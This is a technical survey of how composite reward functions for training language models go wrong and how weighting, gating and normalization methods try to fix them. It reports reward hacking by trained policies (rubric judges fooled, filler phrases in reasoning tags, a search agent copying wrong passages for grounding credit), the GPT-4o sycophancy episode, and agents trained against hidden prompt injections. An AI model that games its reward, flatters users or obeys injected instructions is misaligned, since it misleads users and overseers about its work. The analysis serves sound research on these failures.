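For a given pair of weights, a policy that recognizes harmful requests more accurately makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. The developers of Beam, a large language model, increased the model they used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this cut over-refusals by 48.7% but made performance on harmful requests 3.1% worse, so size didn't remove the trade-off. In the released version, reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance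 with harmless ones by 9.9%. If the percentages compound, the model finished with 3.5% more refusals of harmful requests and 1.6% less compliance with harmless ones than before safety training.

Other studies add or remove a whole component. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained a Llama model with a safety-only reward, which cut the success rate of attacks to 4% in one case and 15% in another. But all 15 saved versions of the model lost to the original on general helpfulness. When the reward also included a helpfulness component, the Llama model beat the original in 59% and 53% of comparisons. The success rate of attacks stayed at or below the safety-only level in three of four runs, so most of the loss in helpfulness was unnecessary for safety. A Qwen model recovered less helpfulness and remained less helpful than its original.

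*CoDeL* (2026) trains agents to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Removing the safety component raised the share of successful attacks from 4.2% to 23.7%. Removing the component for making progress on the user's task raised it to 11.9%, and the agent drifted toward over-refusal. Under attack, this agent completed only 49% of tasks, compared with 79% for a version trained with standard GRPO and 41% for the version without the safety component. Each component helped with both safety and task completion, probably because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions also abandons the user's task.

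In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents lost reward if they broke a restriction. They completed tasks safely in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% for the untrained model and 25.0% for a model trained on the task reward alone. The researchers made sure every task could be finished within the rules, which removes the hardest conflicts. None of these three experiments varies a weight in small steps, so they don't show how many extra refusals come with each reduction in harmful compliance.

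The usual precaution is to train on harmful and harmless requests together. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) does this, scoring responses to harmful requests for safety and responses to harmless or ambiguous ones for completing the task. OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives a high reward only to responses that are both safe and helpful.

Mixing the prompts doesn't prevent every side effect. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) wanted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to consider harmful readings of a request in its reasoning and still give a safe answer. For harmful requests, the reward was the sum of a score for the safety of the answer and a score, capped at 0.3, for harmful content in the reasoning. For harmless requests, the model was rewarded for helpfulness. When every token received credit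 for the total reward, answer safety reached its limit early, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, well beyond what Kim and Kumar considered necessary. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests, and helpfulness fell. It earned no reward there, so it wasn't exploitation and looks more like the interference between components that Schaul and colleagues described. Giving the reasoning and the answer separate credit stabilized the training.

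### User approval: the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

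OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

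Adding a component can do this even if the existing weights stay the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on user ratings. The flattering answer earns a higher total reward if the weight on ratings is more than two thirds of the weight on the primary signal. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.

The episode seems to involve both exploitation and misweighting. OpenAI used the ratings as a sign of quality, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up without improving the answer, so the policy exploited that component. But the ratings were only one signal among several. By OpenAI's account, the primary signal had previously been strong enough to outweigh the reward for flattery, so its loss of influence is a case of misweighting.

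OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The trial measured much the same kind of approval that the new component rewarded, so it was a poor check on whether the component had gone wrong. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes one change at a time.

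Milder versions of this appear in ordinary research runs. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) counted suspicious habits in two Llama-3.1-8B models before and after training on a learned reward. Endings that tried to keep the user engaged became more common by 18 percentage points in the model without a reasoning section and by 23 in the model with one. Self-praise rose by 11 and 22 points, respectively. Neither habit has an obvious benefit for the reader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately plants biases in a judge to study how such habits start.

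### Rubrics: points for mentioning things

Rubric rewards are weighted sums too, with a judge marking each criterion as met or not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used them to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in separate runs. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same responses on the same criteria.

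Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three reference judges. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These figures are probably underestimates, because a criterion didn't count if even one reference judge credited it. But the reference judges are also language models, and each setup had only one training run.

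This is exploitation, because the policy got credit for things its responses didn't contain. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it filled in a claim or reason that the response didn't state, and in 29%, it accepted something that was only related to the criterion. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

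A second problem remained even with a strong judge. When the three reference models graded with the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

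The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that check whether a response contains something, and only 8.6% to criteria for correctness or for leaving something out. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than every way it might be wrong or bloated. Most of the added points went to responses that did meet the criteria, so this part of the damage comes from missing or underweighted criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as correlational.

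*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the addition itself. Its researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases before any training and recorded how the checklist reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless rewording changed it by about 1 point, so the effect of losing the key advice was no larger than noise.

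They then trained Qwen3-4B with different versions of the reward, three times each. Coverage is the score on the kind of checklist used in the training reward, and appropriateness is the score on the physicians' criteria, which the training reward did not include.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
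| Sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that pay only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, judged together as one list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The one alternative set of weights tested didn't help. Changing how the criteria combine, without adding new ones, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues prefer could still account for much of the other two thirds. The judge also rewarded correct, relevant material that no criterion had asked for, which added 22.7 points in medicine. A policy can exploit that by saying more, whatever the weights are.

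Summed rubrics lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement. Judges who saw no rubric also strongly preferred the trained writing model, so a summed rubric can work well.

### The search agent that stopped finding answers

The most detailed account of a composite reward going wrong over time comes from one practitioner's run, an early version of Verma's search agent. With a reward for correctness alone, the agent often answered from memory, or searched and then ignored the results. Verma therefore added four components for good searching:

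$$R = \text{F1} + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

F1 measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. Grounding compares the answer with the passages the agent retrieved. The cost penalty grows with the number of searches, and the redundancy penalty grows with the similarity of the queries. The last penalty applies to malformed commands. Verma gives F1 a weight of 1 and leaves the other weights as symbols.

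Only F1 depends on whether the answer is right. A wrong answer copied from a retrieved passage can earn full marks for grounding, and an agent that makes a single valid search avoids most of the penalties. Verma's log shows what happened:

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving, number of searches under control |
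| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor (no figure) | Responses grew until they hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | No figure | Verma had doubled the length limit |

Exact match is the share of held-out questions where the answer matches the reference answer exactly. It fell by about a quarter between steps 500 and 1,000, while the training score showed no sign of a problem. F1 gives partial credit, so the F1 component may have fallen less.

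The log shows about one search per question, which is what the cost penalty rewards, although Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot. The agent really did save searches, so if it gave up second searches that it needed, the fault is misweighting, with the cost weight set too high. A grounding score of 88% should mean that the retrieved text supports the answers, yet fewer of the answers were right. The agent may have raised this score by reusing words from whatever it found, which would be exploitation. We can't tell from the log how much of the lost accuracy came from skipped searches and how much from reused words.

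The collapse at step 1,302 may be a separate event. Verma first suspected the length limit, because responses were hitting it. When the collapse returned after the limit was doubled, Verma concluded that the structure of the reward was the cause and that changing the weights would only move the problem elsewhere. The second collapse shows that the original limit wasn't the whole cause, but it doesn't show that the summed reward was the cause, since other runs of the search agent broke down when their outputs lost variety. The account also doesn't include a run with smaller weights on the behavioural components. If those components could add at most 0.1 in total, a wrong answer that earned all of it would still score far below a right one. Verma eventually repaired the agent with a gate on correctness.

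### Common causes and different faults

Stopping early, refusing, agreeing with the user and naming another symptom all work on almost any prompt, so training can find them quickly. In retraining runs for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical model lost 20 points of appropriateness in the first 50 steps and only 12 more in the rest of the run. The search agent took longer to decline and was still doing well at step 500.

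More capable models are less prone to some of these failures but not to others. Larger models refused fewer harmless requests, presumably because they could distinguish them from harmful ones. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak rubric judge about equally. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, only the larger networks learned to park on the ramp.

A single run can contain both faults. A lower weight on cost might have led the search agent to look things up a second time, but the agent could still have earned the grounding score with a wrong answer.

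## Can better weights fix the priorities?

If length, format or search cost dominates a training run, the simplest fix is to lower its weight. Liu and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, using the same maths problems and 4,000-token limit as in their equal-weight runs. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained separate models with a length weight of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. The table shows the results on AIME.

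| Length weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the length weight hardly changed the number of violations. Violations rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, where more than 95% of responses still stayed within the limit, compared with 14% before training. Each figure comes from 480 responses, so under GDPO the number over the limit went from about 1 to 7, then 4, then 19 as the weight fell. Liu and colleagues don't mention repeat runs for this sweep, and the dip at 0.5 is probably chance.

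Accuracy under GRPO rose each time the weight fell, by 3.1 points in total. The weight may have had an effect that a count of violations can't show, such as longer responses that still fit within the limit. But accuracy averaged over five benchmarks varied by no more than a point under either method.

### Why behaviour changes in steps

Liu and colleagues attribute the flat response to a difference in difficulty. They argue that the length reward is so much easier to earn than the correctness reward that the model maximizes length first, unless the weight on length is small enough to offset the difference.

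The AIME figures suggest a simpler explanation, that all four weights favoured short responses. Under GDPO at equal weights, the share of responses within the limit rose by 85.4 percentage points and accuracy fell by 2.3. That change raises the weighted sum whenever the length weight is above 0.023/0.854, or about 0.03. For GRPO the break-even weight is about 0.06. Even a weight of 0.25 is between four and nine times the break-even value, so the sum still favours short responses. These figures probably understate the accuracy lost to shorter responses, because training on correctness alone might have raised accuracy above 55.4%. A run with a length weight of 0.03 would help to distinguish the two explanations.

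The same arithmetic explains the steps. The best policy answers briefly only where doing so lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than the length weight. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 therefore changes the policy's behavior only on problems where long reasoning raises that chance by 50 to 100 percentage points, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0.25 only where the gain is 25 to 50 points. If few problems fall in one of these ranges, the corresponding cut changes almost nothing.

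Standard GRPO also cancels the weight in many groups. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, and half of them are short. The short and long answers get totals of 1 and 0 with a length weight of 1, and 0.25 and 0 with a weight of 0.25. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, as they would be with a weight of 0.001. The length weight affects GRPO's advantages only in groups where correctness also varies. GDPO applies its weights after normalizing each component, so a lower length weight does reduce the influence of an all-wrong group relative to others in the batch.

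### Weights that fall as a component improves

A fixed weight that suits the start of training may be wrong once a component has nearly reached its maximum. SA-MRPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, normalizes the components separately, as GDPO does, but recalculates the weights at every step. It uses the saturation ratio s, the batch average as a fraction of the component's range, and replaces each weight w with

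$$\tilde{w} = w\,(1-s)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ controls how sharply the weight falls as headroom shrinks. At γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO. Suppose format has a saturation of 0.95 and correctness 0.3, both with an initial weight of 1. Then γ = 1 gives format a weight of 0.05 and correctness a weight of 0.7, which is 14 times as large. With γ = 0.5, correctness has 3.7 times the weight of format.

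This can change which responses training encourages. Take again the group of 16 rollouts in which half the answers are correct and one of the correct answers has the wrong format. That answer's normalized scores are +1 for correctness and −3.87 for format. Suppose the whole batch has the same averages, so that headroom is 0.5 for correctness and 0.0625 for format. Before the final batch normalization, the advantages are:

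| Response | γ = 0 (GDPO) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | +1.26 | +0.77 | +0.52 |
| Wrong, good format | −0.74 | −0.64 | −0.48 |
| Correct, bad format | −2.87 | −0.26 | +0.26 |

The badly formatted answer changes from discouraged to encouraged at

$$\gamma^{*} = \frac{\ln \chi}{\ln(b_2/b_1)} = \frac{\ln 3.87}{\ln(0.5/0.0625)} \approx 0.65$$

Here χ is the strength of the format score's pull divided by that of the correctness score, before any discount, and b₁ and b₂ are the headrooms of format and correctness. Wang and colleagues prove that the sign changes exactly once if the two scores point in opposite directions and the more saturated one has the stronger pull. Batch normalization can't reverse this change.

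Whether the reversal helps depends on what the format is for. If software discards every answer it can't parse, then above γ = 0.65 training makes a useless response more likely. Headroom measures how much of a component is left to gain, which need not match how much the developer cares about it, so the developer still has to express that priority through w.

Wang and colleagues report that SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. These cover three setups, each tested on five benchmarks. Each method was trained once per setup, so the comparisons rest on three pairs of trained models. Averaged over the benchmarks, SA-MRPO led by 1.8, 1.1 and 1.3 points. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would lead in all three pairs a quarter of the time.

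| Experiment | Training runs per setting | GDPO | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen 7B, three components | 1 | 34.0% | 35.7% |
| Maths, Qwen 3B, two components | 1 | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Maths, Qwen 3B, three components | 1 | 26.9% | 28.2% |
| Brief maths reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 7B, sampled answers | 1 | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Brief maths reasoning, same model, most likely answers | 3 for GDPO, 2 for SA-MRPO | 42.6% | 49.9% |

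The 3B model with two components also had a sweep over γ. Average accuracy was 27.5% to 28.0% at the four values from 0.25 to 1, compared with 26.4% at γ = 0. However, all four are compared with the same single baseline run, which may have scored low by chance.

On programming problems, SA-MRPO's programs passed more tests than GDPO's on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, but on two of those three, more of them failed to compile or crashed. On the fourth, SA-MRPO did worse on both measures.

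### A variance rule that restores the plain sum

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, adjust weights by variance instead of headroom. Their method also starts with separately normalized components, but gives more weight to those that vary more within the group:

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}$$

Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward with a wide spread gives a stronger learning signal, and that a narrow spread is mostly noise. MO-GRPO and GDPO instead divide each reward by its standard deviation σ, which raises the relative weight of rewards with a narrow spread.

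The two operations cancel, because multiplying a normalized score by σ gives back the original score's distance from the group mean. The advantage becomes

$$A = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_k))}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}$$

DVAO uses the same numerator as standard GRPO, so within a group it keeps the exchange rates the developer chose. It gives more weight to high-variance components only in comparison with GDPO. Its denominator differs from GRPO's in that it adds the components' standard deviations instead of taking the standard deviation of the sum.

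With spreads of 0.3 for correctness and 0.9 for length, DVAO divides by their sum, 1.2. GRPO divides by the spread of the summed reward, which is 0.95 if the two components are uncorrelated and 0.79 if their correlation is −0.5. DVAO's advantages are therefore 79% as large as GRPO's in the first case and 66% in the second, so DVAO gives relatively less influence to groups in which the components conflict. Jiang and colleagues prove that DVAO's advantages are never larger than GRPO's and credit this for steadier training. But a uniform reduction would matter little with their optimizer, AdamW, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so any benefit seems more likely to come from the shift of influence between groups.

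The table compares DVAO with the plain weighted sum and GDPO. Compliance means staying within 4,000 tokens for maths and using the right format for tool calls.

| Task and model | Plain sum: accuracy / compliance | GDPO | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 39.0% / 96.4% | 13.4% / 97.8% | 42.2% / 99.9% |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 46.3% / 98.7% | 14.7% / 99.99% | 47.5% / 99.9% |
| Tools, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0% / 60.5% | 52.7% / 65.9% | 56.7% / 76.7% |
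| Tools, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4% / 76.4% | 60.1% / 68.1% | 63.0% / 79.2% |

DVAO beats the plain sum in every row, by 1.2 to 5.6 points of accuracy, but Jiang and colleagues don't report repeat training runs. Their GDPO results for maths also look like failed training, because both models finished far below their untrained scores of 25.8% and 33.3%. A version that normalized the components separately and added them, without GDPO's batch step, reached 38.8% and 45.4%, so separate normalization alone can't explain GDPO's low scores. When Wang and colleagues trained each method three times on another model, GDPO scored higher than DVAO, at 42.6% against 40.0%.

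Jiang and colleagues also swept the accuracy weight from 0.1 to 0.9, giving the remaining weight to length or format. They report that results with the plain sum soon stopped changing as the accuracy weight rose and that GDPO's results fluctuated without a clear pattern, which fits the uneven response in the sweep by Liu and colleagues.

### When is variance signal, and when is it noise?

In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue against equal variance in more detail. They say the small differences left in a nearly mastered component are random. In their example, normalization increases fluctuations of 0.05 to 1.41, nearly as large as another component's real differences, and reverses the ranking of two responses. They weight each component by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), calculated over the batch.

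For a pass-or-fail component with pass rate p, this equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

For pass/fail components, the coefficient of variation falls steadily as the pass rate rises, so SAW behaves much like SA-MRPO with γ = 0.5, plus an extra boost for components that rarely pass. The methods differ more on graded scores. If a judge gives every response about 0.2 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the coefficient is 0.05 and SAW gives the component little weight, while SA-MRPO gives it a lot because the mean score is 0.8 below the maximum.

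He and colleagues trained models to call tools and found that correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, when format was only starting to improve. SAW made format, the less important component, improve faster. Adding SAW raised accuracy on the tool-calling benchmark by 0.1 to 1.0 points across two model sizes and two base methods. These figures are averages over four rounds of testing and don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

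SAW's clearest advantage is its speed. Dynamic reward weighting, the gradient-based method that Lu and colleagues used to track accuracy, conciseness and clarity, needs a separate gradient for each component. In He and colleagues' tests, it made each step 2.6 to 2.9 times as long, while SAW added less than 3% to the step time. The two methods' accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points in three of the four comparisons, and SAW led by 0.75 points in the fourth.

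The example in *SAW* is convincing for a noisy judge but less convincing for the tool-calling task, where fixed rules calculate both scores. One response in 16 with the wrong format is a real failure, even if the variance is small. A large variance can also be noise, as in the bandit experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, where the most variable reward was the least informative. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that DVAO may give too much weight to a badly designed reward whose scores vary at random.

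Variance alone can't settle the matter, because it adds two things together. If a score is the real property t plus an independent scoring error e, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

Scoring every response twice would separate real variance from noise. If the errors are independent, the covariance between the two scores estimates Var(t), the real variance. Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 within a group. If the two rounds correlate at 0.2, only a fifth of the variance is real, and normalizing the component mostly amplifies noise. If they correlate at 0.9, the small differences are worth learning from. A judge with a consistent bias would pass this test, so the repeat scores should come from a different judge or from people.

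The repeat scores would show which kind of variance a component has, but training runs would still be needed to find which weighting rule handles it best. A fair test would train every method several times on a reliable component, with random error added in half the runs. Wang and colleagues did part of this with a 3-billion-parameter model by setting the length reward to zero for a random 10% or 30% of responses, regardless of their actual length. The table shows how the 30% change affected correctness, which had risen by about 10 to 12 points in training with the intact reward.

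| Method | Change in correctness with 30% of length rewards zeroed |
|---|---|
| DVAO | −10.2 points |
| GDPO | −5.9 points |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | −2.7 points |
| SAW | −2.3 points |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | −2.1 points |

At 10%, no method's score changed by more than 0.4 points. DVAO's large loss is expected from a rule that leaves high-variance noise at full strength, but each figure comes from a single run.

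SA-MRPO is also vulnerable to this. If nearly every response is short enough, length has headroom of perhaps 0.01. With a correctness headroom of 0.7 and γ = 0.75, length's weight relative to correctness is 0.04. Zeroing 30% of the length rewards raises length's apparent headroom to about 0.3 and its relative weight to 0.53. Most of the length component's contribution is then noise.

### Responses that pull in two directions

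Some methods deal with conflict one response at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, normalize the components separately and then ignore any rollout that scores above average on one component and below average on another. A softer version keeps a rollout if enough of its signal survives the addition:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_k\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k A_k\right|} > \tau$$

The method also reduces the influence of prompts that lose many rollouts.

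In the group of 16, the strict rule drops the badly formatted correct answer. It also drops all eight wrong answers, because their good format puts them slightly above average on the format component. Only the seven correct, well-formatted responses remain, and all of them have positive advantages, so the group no longer contains an example to discourage. Each of the nine dropped responses has a ratio of 0.59, so the softer rule keeps them all at τ = 0.5 and drops them all at τ = 0.8.

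The researchers trained each method five times on tool calling. With two components, the strict version's accuracy was 1.3 to 1.7 points above the best baseline on three models. The standard deviations between its runs were 1.6 to 5.0 points, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance. They also report better helpfulness and safety, but they scored the final test with the same reward models they used to train the policies.

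*GPDPO* (2026) recovers some of the discarded information by comparing responses in pairs. A badly formatted correct answer scores higher on correctness but lower on format than a well-formatted wrong one. But it is clearly worse than a well-formatted correct answer, and training can use that comparison. Late in a representative run, the method's correctness reward averaged 1.63, compared with 1.42 for GRPO and 1.40 for GD²PO.

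For creative writing, Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, change the size of a penalty from group to group. One model scores the quality of the writing, and another checks whether the text follows instructions such as a word limit. Their method subtracts a penalty δ from every text that breaks a rule, large enough to put all such texts below the group average:

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\,g - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

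The group has n texts, of which k break a rule. The highest quality score among those k is r_max, and g is how far below the average rule-breaking texts must score. Suppose three stories score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks the word limit, and g is 1. The penalty is then (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5, so training encourages only the first story. If every text breaks a rule, the formula divides by zero, so the researchers discard the group.

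On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a fixed equal-weight average of the two scores gave 7.13 out of 10 for writing and 84.0% for following instructions. The adjustable penalty gave 7.34 and 87.1%. Adding a filter to remove uninformative groups gave 7.93 and 86.7%, so most of the improvement in writing came from the filter. Equal weights were the only fixed weights tested, and a heavier weight on following instructions might have closed some of the gap. Human evaluators preferred the new method's text to the fixed-weight model's on 33.5% of 200 prompts, and the rest were ties or losses.

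### The same total, divided differently

Wang and colleagues ran most of these methods on the same task, training the 7B DeepSeek-R1 model to give correct, short responses. Responses received the full length score up to 1,024 tokens and zero from 2,048 tokens. The comparison included an adapted version of Focal Reward, which estimates saturation separately for each criterion in a rubric. The original method compares responses in pairs, so the adapted version's result is only a rough guide to the original's performance. Benchmark accuracy comes from two or three training runs, and reward scores from three.

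| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Average tokens | Correctness score | Length score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 | 0.327 | 0.419 | 0.75 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 | 0.430 | 0.996 | 1.43 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 | 0.452 | 0.996 | 1.45 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.45 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3% | 574 | 0.474 | 0.989 | 1.46 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 | 0.510 | 0.927 | 1.44 |
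| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.46 |

The sums are almost identical. SA-MRPO and SAW gained correctness mainly by giving up some of the length score. That result is better only for a developer who values correctness more than the equal weights implied. At its final scores, SA-MRPO weights length about a quarter as much as correctness. The natural comparison would be GDPO with a fixed length weight of 0.25, but the results don't include that run.

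SA-MRPO seems to have done slightly better than SAW at the same length. Its correctness score was 2.3 points higher, while each method's runs had a standard deviation of less than a point. It is also the only trained model to beat the untrained one on the benchmarks, by 2.1 points with a standard deviation of the same size. The untrained model's score is puzzling because it includes 50% on AIME with a cap of 4,096 tokens, yet in tests by Liu and colleagues, what appears to be the same model went past 4,000 tokens on 85.6% of its AIME responses.

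When the length score kept rising as answers shortened to zero tokens, AIME accuracy was only 7.3% for SA-MRPO and 5.2% for GDPO. Those figures come from sampled answers and one run each, but the difference in sampling can hardly explain such low scores. Changing the length component's share of the update gives only limited protection when that component rewards ever shorter answers.

### Where reweighting stops helping

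SA-MRPO keeps a component's weight high even if the policy can't earn the rest of that component's reward, for instance because a checker rejects some correct answers. The high weight does no direct harm as long as all the rollouts in each group get the same score on that component. But if the rejections vary at random within groups, the component adds a lot of noise to the update.

If correctness doesn't vary within any group, the discount on length has no effect either, because batch normalization scales the remaining advantages back up to a standard deviation of 1. Length then determines the whole update, no matter how saturated its reward is.

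A component that has reached its maximum may also decline once its weight is low. Wang and colleagues show when this can begin. Write g for a component's gradient, the direction that improves it fastest. A small step along the combined gradient makes component a worse if

$$\sum_{k \ne a} \tilde{w}_k\; g_a \cdot g_k \;<\; -\,\tilde{w}_a\,\lVert g_a \rVert^2$$

The left side is the effect of the other components, which is negative if they conflict with component a. The right side shrinks towards zero as a's weight falls, so even a mild conflict becomes enough to satisfy the inequality.

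The rule partly corrects itself, because a score that declines gains headroom, which raises its weight. At γ = 1, a fall in saturation from 0.99 to 0.90 multiplies the weight by ten. In the comparison of methods, the length score settled at 0.899 with γ = 1, compared with 0.997 under GDPO. That is acceptable for a preference about length, but it would not be for a safety check that has to pass 99.9% of the time, because the tenfold increase in weight would come only after the failures had started.

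Exploitation can lead an adaptive rule to lower a component's weight or to keep it high. When a model fills its reasoning tags with a stock phrase, the format score reaches its maximum and SA-MRPO lowers the weight as if the model had learned to reason there. The filler stays, because nothing in the reward favours replacing it. When a policy is still finding new ways to fool a judge, the judge's score has room to rise and varies within groups, so SA-MRPO, SAW and DVAO can all leave it with a large share of the update. In both cases, the rule bases the weight on the same scores that the policy has learned to exploit.

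## When does a gate, cap or constraint work better than a weight?

Liu and colleagues had to cut the length weight to 0.25 before responses on AIME broke the length limit noticeably more often. A short wrong answer still earned something at every weight they tried. A gate ends that payment by making one component pay only when another reaches a threshold t:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{length}} & \text{if } r_{\text{correct}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

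### Brevity that pays only for correct answers

Liu and colleagues tested this on the same maths problems, giving the length point only to correct responses. Here are four rollouts scored with and without that condition, using standard GRPO advantages and both weights set to 1.

| Rollout | Sum | Advantage | Gated total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short | 2 | +1.41 | 2 | +1.51 |
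| B: correct, long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| C: wrong, short | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| D: wrong, long | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |

A scores highest under both the sum and the gate. B, the long correct answer, ties with C, the short wrong one, under the sum, but the gate puts B ahead. With a length weight of 2, the sum would rank C above B, whereas under the gate C earns nothing at any length weight.

The change matters more on a hard problem where no response is both correct and short. Suppose one response is correct and long, two are wrong and short, and one is wrong and long. Under the sum, the correct response and the two short wrong ones all get +0.58. Under the gate, the correct response gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58.

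The gate doesn't remove every trade between accuracy and length, though. Take again the invented model whose careful answers are correct 70% of the time and short 20% of the time, and whose brief answers are correct 50% of the time and always short. If careful answers are equally likely to be short whether right or wrong, the gated averages are

$$\text{careful: } 0.7 + 0.14w \qquad\qquad \text{brief: } 0.5 + 0.5w$$

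With the gate, brief answers earn the higher reward only when w is above 0.56, compared with 0.25 under the sum, because lower accuracy now also reduces the brevity reward. At equal weights, the model still gives up 20 points of accuracy. But the gate removes the incentive to give up all of it, because brief answers that are never correct now earn nothing.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fit this mixed picture. The averages cover AIME and four other maths benchmarks.

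| | Untrained | GRPO, sum | GRPO, gate | GDPO, sum | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| AIME responses over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| Average accuracy | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Average over the limit | 54.2% | 0.9% | 10.7% | 0.2% | 4.9% |

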